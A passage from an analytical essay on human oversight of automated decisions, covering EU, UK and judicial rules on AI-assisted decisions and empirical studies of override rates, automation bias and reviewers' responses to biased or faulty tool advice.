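Uber has appealed the fine, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October. On 4 November, the law firm Mills & Reeve still described the fine as under appeal in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

If the authority's account is right, there was no reviewer, so the case does not test how much thought a reviewer must give. It does bear on whether interim measures count as decisions. On fraud, Uber argues that software only paused the account and a person took the serious step. The authority treats the pause as a decision too, since a driver whose account is blocked earns nothing. The same reasoning would apply to the welfare office described earlier, where software suspends payments and a reviewer has five days to restore them, because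 the parent could lose his flat while the suspension was still provisional.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the provision on which the fine rests. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would turn the article from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may decide by automated means alone. An organisation could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the decision instead. PPC Land thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. Perhaps it would, but Uber would still have had to show that it needed these deactivations for its contracts with drivers, and to let drivers contest them before a human. The proposal had not become law when the authority announced the fine.

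### The AI Act

The GDPR applies to any software that decides about people, however simple. The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems and places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" ones. These include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its tool does only preparatory work, but not if the tool profiles people. The welfare office's tool profiles people every night, so its provider could not avoid the label by calling the tool "triage".

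The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the tool or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, build in oversight measures where technically feasible, and identify any measures that the deployer has to carry out. The overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are invented.

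| What Article 14 requires the tool to make possible | In the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | The reviewer knows that only about a quarter of flags are correct |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her of recent wrong flags |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 87 is not a probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can dismiss the flag herself |
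| Intervene or stop the tool | She can halt the nightly run after a faulty data import |

Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. The office must monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public bodies must also carry out the Article 27 impact assessment.

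Most of these requirements concern the overseer's ability to intervene, and hardly any concern how the overseer reviews a case. Marek may still confirm every flag even if the provider supplies an excellent override button and his office trains him for a week. A regulator could argue that a tool is not "effectively overseen" if its reviewer never opens a file, and that an office that notices this has to act. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not expressly require a reviewer to weigh the effect on the individual.

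The law comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is important because if two officers each miss one false match in five, independently of each other, both will miss about one in 25. If the second officer simply trusts the first, they will still miss one in five.

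EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to detention or deportation. Training slides published by the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, quote the exception followed by three question marks and three exclamation marks.

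Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer if the decision was based on output from most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so this right covers much of what the GDPR leaves out when Ilse decides properly. The office would have to tell the parent what the flag contributed and what Ilse made of it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU or national law may restrict it.

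These rules do not help the parent yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as welfare, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, so lawyers may dispute whether the delay covers it, but a claimant could hardly rely on it with confidence before the list of high-risk uses applies. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design of those systems changed significantly in the meantime. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Until the duties apply, a claimant who objects that an official merely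 rubber-stamped the AI's output has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR's text after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a standard that EU law leaves to guidelines. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

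The consequences are milder, however. Mills & Reeve explain that an organisation may now base automated decisions on its legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. The old restriction remains mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other data, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

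For the parent, this moves human judgment from before the suspension to after it. A British office with a suitable legal basis could let software stop his payment, as long as he could then reach someone able to restore it. Whether this protects him depends on how quickly that person acts. A tool for disability benefits would face stricter conditions because it would use health data.

The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A regulation could exclude ninety-second reviews. It could also declare a particular procedure sufficient, and an office that followed it would then meet the requirement even if its reviewers gave the cases little thought.

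Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, requires reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account. This demanding standard tests reviewers' reasoning and fits the new statutory wording, but a court need not follow the guidance.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to go further. In February 2026, as part of its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it examined whether existing regulators had enough money and power. Computer Weekly, in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), counted at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In its report of 14 September, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It agreed with the 2025 Act that a reviewer's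 mere presence is not enough, but went beyond the Act's wording by calling for reviewers to be independent enough to form their own view. The committee's recommendations are not binding, and a government update a week earlier had not listed a comprehensive AI bill.

### Judges who use AI

Judges already have a duty to give reasons, and rules on their use of AI can build on that duty. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. A judge who considers the score must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

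The court required written warnings with every score. Judges must read, among other things, that the company keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should. A warning informs a judge but does not determine how she uses the information.

The independent factors are a weak safeguard for a similar reason. At sentencing, Loomis's trial judge told him that the tool had identified him as a high risk to the community. At a later hearing, the judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That is the right question to consider, but the only evidence was the word of the judge whose decision was under review. A judge can nearly always find another factor in a criminal file, as Dana can in a benefit file.

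In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of a chatbot. The judge, in Cartagena, had upheld an autistic child's claim to therapy without fees. He put legal questions to ChatGPT, including whether such a child was exempt from payment, and quoted the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no violation of the right to a fair procedure, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must disclose their use of AI and verify its output. It also required the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines.

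The Colombian court thus made its ruling depend on whether the judge had reached a decision before consulting the chatbot, and no other authority discussed here makes the order so plainly decisive. The order matters because a judge who has already worked through the case can compare the chatbot's answer with their own. But deciding first doesn't guarantee that the judge will consider the chatbot's answer with an open mind, and other people can't easily check when the judge decided. A judge who asked the chatbot first could also reason well, if they would have rejected a bad answer.

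Italy's shorter rule, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Article 14 gives AI a supporting role in public administration and leaves an official solely responsible for the result. On a strict reading of Article 15, a judge who adopts a machine's assessment of the evidence without checking it has not made the assessment that the law reserves to her. In practice, her signature will usually be accepted as proof that she did, unless the judgment contains an invented precedent or some other trace of copying.

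### Reasoning or arrangement

The regimes differ in what they would catch. The table applies them to someone who confirms outputs without reading them, like Marek, and to someone who approves on sight and then writes good reasons, like Dana. It assumes that each rule applied to their work.

| Rule | What it examines | Marek | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Whether a competent person considered the relevant data and influenced the result | Fails | Hard to catch |
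| *Ligue des droits humains* | Whether a person reviewed each match by objective criteria and kept a record | Fails | Hard to catch |
| Article 14 AI Act | Whether the tool makes oversight possible | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Article 26 AI Act | Whether the deployer appointed and supported suitable people | Probably passes | Passes |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Whether involvement was meaningful and, if not, whether safeguards exist | Lawful only with safeguards | Hard to catch |
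| *Loomis* | Whether the judge names independent factors | Fails | Passes |
| Ruling T-323 | Whether the judge reasoned before using the tool | Fails | Fails, if anyone can prove it |
| Italian Law 132 | Whether a judge took the decision | Passes in form | Passes in form |

European data protection law in principle tests the reviewer's reasoning, but investigators mostly have to rely on evidence of how the review was organised. They can ask for training records, job descriptions, override rates and the time each file stayed open. This evidence can show that Marek could not have considered a claim, because three minutes is too short to read forty files. The AI Act will probably make such evidence easier to obtain because it requires deployers to keep logs, but a log of the tool's operation need not record what the reviewer opened.

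Dana's records would look almost perfect. An authority can check whether she meets the British standard of weighing up and Wisconsin's requirement of independent factors only by reading what she writes, and she writes well. To expose her, it would have to give her a file in which the tool was wrong and see whether she noticed, which none of these rules expressly requires.

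## Do people catch the mistakes of the tools they use?

People catch some of a tool's mistakes, mostly those that contradict something they can see for themselves. They are much worse at noticing a mistake when nothing in the file reveals it. The evidence comes from official records of how often reviewers depart from a tool's output, field studies of judges and social workers, and experiments in which researchers planted mistakes.

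### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The tool scored 24 items, eight from the register and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal.

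Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to labour ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, gives a similar figure of just under 1 per cent. Yet many counsellors evidently knew how to override the tool, since 49.3 per cent had done so at least once.

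Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong, because no later event shows which profile a person should have had. But an override rate of 0.58 per cent would be right only if the tool was correct more than 99 times in 100. That is hard to believe, because the tool relied on hurried interviews, 69 per cent of which took four minutes or less in 2015. The form listed 22 possible reasons why a person had difficulty finding work. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although counsellors heard both repeatedly.

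The low rate also leaves out a good deal of human influence. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska what they did when a homeless person's answer did not fit the form. One chose "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the missing address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Her choice changes the tool's input, so the records show no override even though she has affected the result. Others used their own judgment to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score was, which cut that person off from help.

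In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as an inmate committing another violent crime. The ratings inform decisions about prison leave and parole. Around 100 "validators" decide whether to accept the tool's rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators' rating matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure is his estimate, not a published count.

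Such a high rate of agreement looks worrying in light of an official report from 2014. The tool had rated 77 per cent of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43 per cent of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of the inmates rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures are consistent if about 110 in 1,000 inmates reoffend. The tool would then rate 85 of those 110 as medium or high risk, along with 383 of the other 890. If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, and every change correctly lowered one that was too high, 333 inmates who would not reoffend would still be rated medium or high risk.

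However, many of these 333 ratings may not be mistakes that anyone could have caught. If an inmate with a one-in-five chance of reoffending does not reoffend, his rating was not necessarily wrong. Validators also cannot check what an inmate will do next year, whereas documents can usually show whether the parent is entitled to his benefit today.

The Catalan figures are also old. Euronews (2024) reports that the tool began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016. One of its creators believes this has reduced false classifications. An audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, based on data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. However, it found that the algorithm failed to identify inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. Another update was due in 2025.

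Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases. They could raise the rating but not lower it, so this figure does not measure how often they thought it was too high. The interior ministry replaced this version in January 2025.

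The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal concludes that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgment because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. He may be right, but agreement with the automated rating in 95 per cent of cases doesn't prove it. A validator who carefully reads the interview answers that RisCanvi uses to calculate a rating would often reach the same rating.

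### How to read an override rate

If reviewers in the welfare office override 5 per cent of the tool's 650 flags, they override about 33. Since 490 of the flags are wrong, they accept at least 457 wrong ones, even if every override is correct. The same rate could be ideal for a more accurate tool. The table shows the best and worst possible results for three invented tools that each produce 650 flags.

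| Wrong flags | Overrides at 5% | Wrong flags that get through, at best | Wrong flags that get through, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 33 | 457 | 490 |
| 65 | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| 33 | 33 | 0 | 33 |

In the worst case, reviewers dismiss only correct flags. With the nearly perfect tool in the last row, an override rate of exactly 5 per cent could mean that reviewers caught every mistake, or that they caught none and let 33 frauds go.

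A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching mistakes either. If reviewers threw out 490 flags at random, their override rate would be 75 per cent, the same as the tool's error rate. But about 121 honest claimants would still lose their benefit, and about 121 fraudulent ones would keep it.

To find out whether reviewers can tell wrong flags from correct ones, the office needs to know what share of each they dismiss. A reviewer who dismisses 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the correct ones dismisses 408 in total, an override rate of 63 per cent. Someone who dismisses 63 per cent at random has the same override rate, but dismisses only 308 wrong flags instead of 392, and 100 correct ones instead of 16. The office can calculate these shares only if it independently investigates a sample of the claims, including some whose flags the reviewers dismissed.

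Override rates also leave out cases the tool missed. The welfare office's tool fails to flag 40 of the 200 fraudulent claims, and reviewers can't override it on these because they never see them. In a prison, there may be no output to override. *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), in the Catalan newspaper Ara, reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 inmates involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Either staff had not yet assessed them, or their assessment had passed its six-month limit.

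### A faulty score in Pittsburgh

Researchers studying a working office rarely know which of a tool's outputs were wrong when the reviewer saw them. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, let them find out. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child who may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has helped by calculating a score from 1 to 20 from administrative records. The tool estimates the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home and the chance of another report about the child. It shows the worker the highest result for any child in the family.

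Some time after the launch, the county found that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Workers had therefore seen incorrect scores, though the errors were often small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) later compared the workers' decisions with both the scores they had seen and the correct ones.

The tool did influence the workers, because their decisions followed its assessments more closely after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score that the fault had distorted, and they did not overlook cases whose scores were too low. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a score that ignored a family's long history could seem odd to them even if they didn't know about the fault.

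Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias where the tool scored the risk of placement outside the home at 18 or more. In these cases, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The workers may have believed the high scores or wanted to avoid asking for approval.

This is better evidence that people catch mistakes than an override rate is, because the researchers knew which scores were faulty and had not caused the faults themselves. But a score counted as faulty only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. The model could also be wrong about a family when its inputs were right, and the study can't show how often workers noticed that.

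The workers also kept racial disparities smaller than the tool alone would have produced. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar effect, which they attribute to decisions in which workers relied on more than the score. However, disparities were neither better nor worse than before the tool was introduced. The workers kept the tool from widening the gap, which is valuable, but this doesn't show that they chose the right families to investigate.

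A more recent study in Colorado observed workers as they talked. Douglas County randomly gave some of its screening teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20, while other teams worked without it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of the teams' meetings, which covered 207 reports. They found only two occasions when caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score. Many of the 207 reports went to teams without the score, so the rate among teams that had it is higher than two in 207, but the number is still very small.

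The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or certain risk factors and lacked information about the family's situation. These can be good reasons, but they can also excuse a caseworker from reconsidering a mistaken first impression, since they would sound equally plausible whether the score was right or wrong. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The teams were willing to look at the score but rarely let it change their minds. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it could be just as bad for a child whom the tool had correctly identified as being in danger.

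### Bail judges

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. Researchers have difficulty finding out whether judges do better when they depart from the algorithm's advice, because they can see what defendants do with their freedom only if the judge releases them.

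*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. What happened to the people whom lenient judges released is therefore a guide to what those detained by strict judges would have done. The study found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

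A court could not distinguish the two groups by override rates alone. Giving every judge more freedom to depart from the algorithm would probably make decisions worse on average, but removing that freedom would eliminate the good corrections along with the bad ones.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a more favourable view of the judge, based on a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw an algorithmic risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Seeing it did not significantly improve decisions about whether to demand cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, with or without the assessment, and tended to impose unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

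These results do not necessarily conflict. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms. Angelova and colleagues also examined whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's advice, while the Dane County trial tested whether the advice improved the judge's decisions. If the Dane County judge was one of the minority who use their own information well, a weak algorithm would have done little to improve her decisions.

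Judges can also introduce bias through their choice of which scores to override. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) cites a study of Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessments compulsory in 2011. Judges released more defendants before trial at first, but the effect almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

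### Experiments with biased advice

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance what the tool gets wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes one of the largest such experiments on discrimination, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

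The researchers first recruited 528 people as job or loan applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict from an applicant's profile who would do well at each task. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not have access to either characteristic.

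Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

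The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the bias based on nationality. Professionals who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italian applicants.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. But the summary leaves out how weakly people followed the models. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps above the rival's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm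 aversion, a reluctance to rely on a tool's advice, rather than automation bias.

The professionals frequently disagreed with the tool, yet its bias still affected their decisions as a group, so frequent overrides are not enough to protect people. A slight influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of decisions, is enough to disadvantage women, even if no single reviewer defers to the tool.

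The experiment is a less direct test of whether people can catch discrimination, because nobody had asked the professionals to prevent it and their pay gave them a reason to follow any model that predicted well. A few of them later said in interviews that they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the tool. An office that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination would at least have to tell them that this is part of their job.

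People followed biased advice from a simulated AI model in a University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the model favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

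The experiments' designs may explain much of the difference. In the American experiment, Wilson and colleagues made the candidates similar in quality, so participants often had no obvious reason to prefer one, and the recommendation could break the tie. In the European experiment, the candidates differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had views about all of these. A personnel office that has already narrowed 200 applications to five good ones is closer to the American experiment, so a biased ranking is dangerous at that stage.

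### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Automation bias is a useful term only if people defer to software more than to a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that human consultants had. They told both groups that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

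The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. In the first study, only 11.5 per cent of participants given the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent of those given the consultants' score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. Most dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. In some versions, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan-sounding surname instead of a typically Dutch one.

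| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the consultants? | Followed the score more when the name fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | No | Yes, with no significant difference between algorithm and consultants |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Citizens in the second study were more willing to dismiss a teacher for a low score if her name was El Amrani, regardless of who or what had produced the score. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which broke while they were preparing the third study, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the citizens in training and occupation, and may have been more careful to give the socially acceptable answer. The experiment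 cannot separate these explanations.

The first study shows that people readily ignore a number when contrary evidence is next to it on the screen. It does not prove that its participants caught a mistake, because nobody had established whether the score or the personnel officer was right about the teacher. People who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy also had a reason to take the score more seriously than most of them did.

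### When the mistake takes skill to see

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. A system that they believed to be AI suggested a grade for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. For 12 of the other 40 mammograms, it suggested a wrong grade, and the evidence against that grade was in the image.

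| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The beginners among these radiologists did almost as well as the veterans when the tool's suggestion was right. The veterans did better when it was wrong, but even they gave the wrong grade more than half the time. An office that tests its reviewers on ordinary cases, in which the tool is usually right, would learn very little about their ability to notice mistakes.

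Language models make the problem harder because they supply an argument as well as an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, while those with unaltered recommendations scored about 85 per cent.

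The trial tested how doctors respond to a confident, well-written recommendation that is wrong. The researchers wrote the errors, so the finding doesn't depend much on GPT-4o's abilities. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and make fewer mistakes of many kinds, but this might even make the reviewer's task harder, since she would see fewer errors and have less reason to expect one. The trial had 44 participants and an artificial time limit, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how often doctors would miss such errors in a hospital.

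In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making an AI tool's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants in three experiments classified images in an invented medical task, some with help from a system that consistently made the same kind of mistake. When the help ended, those who had received it kept making that mistake on their own.

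People can learn to disregard poor advice only if they find out that it was poor. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they get no such feedback in their jobs. In the welfare office, a reviewer who wrongly suspends an honest parent's benefits may hear nothing more about it. If the parent gives up, the file looks the same as a caught fraudster's. If the parent appeals and wins four months later, the news may reach the legal department but not the reviewer.

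Feedback does not guarantee good judgment either. Fogliato and colleagues review research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make a mistake stop relying on it even when they know it is more accurate than a human expert. A reviewer who remembers one notorious wrong flag may begin to dismiss correct ones.

### Why the findings differ

Many of the differences come from how easy the mistake was to see. The Dutch participants saw a low score next to a good written evaluation, and the call workers in Allegheny County sometimes saw a low score next to a worrying family history. A radiologist has to find the evidence against the tool's output in the image herself, and will see it only if she knows what to look for.

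Discrimination is the hardest of a tool's mistakes to notice. Anyone who follows a recommendation to hire a man rather than a woman can usually point to something on his CV that justifies it, and may be right in that case. The bias, like the excess flags for foreign-born parents, appears only when someone compares many decisions, as Dribia did with the Catalan prison data.

Outside information seems to help reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. The successful bail judges seem to have had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and the Allegheny workers had spoken to the caller. A reviewer who sees only the tool's data doesn't have this advantage and couldn't, for example, learn about the parent's sister from the screen alone.

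Expertise helps when it lets people recognize the tool's mistake. It more than doubled the radiologists' chance of rejecting a wrong suggestion. The human resources and banking professionals also had relevant experience, but it gave them no comparable advantage against the discriminatory model. They may have been good at judging interviews and still have had no way to see that the model's preference for men was unjustified. A bail judge can have twenty years of experience without being good at prediction, because she never sees what the people she detained would have done if released.

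Experts and laypeople can both gain from a tool that is usually right. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) asked members of the public, students, and professionals to predict whether people released from prison would return within two years. Support from a machine learning version of RisCanvi systematically made their predictions more accurate. People can benefit in this way even if they miss planted errors. If a tool is right in nine cases out of ten and a person alone in seven, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it, even though she will catch none of its mistakes. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza rates the RisCanvi tool used in Catalonia as about as accurate as human experts, so they have less to gain by simply deferring to it. He also found it more lenient than prison officials, so inmates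 may often be worse off when officials depart from it.

The stakes could affect the results, because a participant who earns about six euros has less reason to examine a recommendation than a social worker who might leave a child in danger. High stakes may also make people watch for only one kind of mistake. The Allegheny workers were good at noticing scores that were too low, the kind of error that leaves an endangered child without an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had calculated wrongly. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. A fraud department that fears headlines about stolen benefits may be more likely to notice errors that favour claimants than errors that harm them.

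Experiments also leave out most of the conditions in which people work. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, argues that research has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected policy, organisation, professional standards and technology, all of which shape how caseworkers oversee a tool. This is a reason to distrust any single estimate of how often people catch mistakes. For example, a counsellor might correct a profile if her office gives her half an hour to review it, but confirm the same profile if she has only four minutes.

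### Correct decisions and justified decisions

Nearly all these studies measure whether people reached the right answer or treated groups equally. The second measure is directly relevant to one fundamental right, equal treatment. But hardly any measure whether a reviewer considered how a decision would affect the person and whether its aim justified that effect. A reviewer who did consider this can even score lower on accuracy.

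Suppose 60 of the welfare office's 160 correct flags concern small sums, such as 90 euros of undeclared wages, for which stopping a family's whole income would be disproportionate. One reviewer keeps paying these 60 families and recovers the money through small deductions, which is the correct application of the law. In a study that recorded only whether reviewers accepted each flag, she would appear to have let 38 per cent of the frauds through, while a colleague who suspended payments in all 160 cases without considering whether the families could pay their rent would get a perfect score.

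The bail studies have a similar problem. Researchers can count a release as a mistake if the defendant later misses a hearing. But the judge may have known there was a one-in-five chance of this and released him anyway, because he would have lost his job if detained and the hearing concerned a minor theft. Her prediction would then have been correct and her decision defensible, but researchers who have only the outcome cannot distinguish her from a judge who misread the file.

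Some studies come closer to the question. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed only 13 volunteers, but found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which is a form of weighing. The Colorado transcripts record what caseworkers said before they decided, but the researchers were studying how caseworkers used the score. Raina and colleagues graded the steps of a proportionality analysis, but a language model had produced the analysis. Nobody appears to have given human reviewers correct flags, varied only how badly a suspension would hurt the family, and recorded whether their decisions changed.

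## Why does review turn into routine approval, and who pays for it?

Marek, who confirms forty suspensions without opening a file, may have read files as carefully as Ilse when he started the job, and he could have stopped without anyone telling him to. Several pressures push reviewers towards agreement. Each needs its own explanation because relieving one can leave the others in place.

### Attention

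Skipping a check on a tool that has often been right saves effort and can be sensible. It becomes automation bias when the reviewer trusts the tool more than its record justifies. The tool's output also affects what she looks for. In the parent's case, the screen lists a second adult and three cash deposits, so the reviewer searches the file for evidence on those points and may skim the page with the letter from the refuge.

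A number can also cause anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first figure they see. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. A reviewer has more reason to start from a score of 87, because the score, unlike the wheel, has some relevance to the parent she is assessing. She then adjusts downwards as she reads and may stop too soon.

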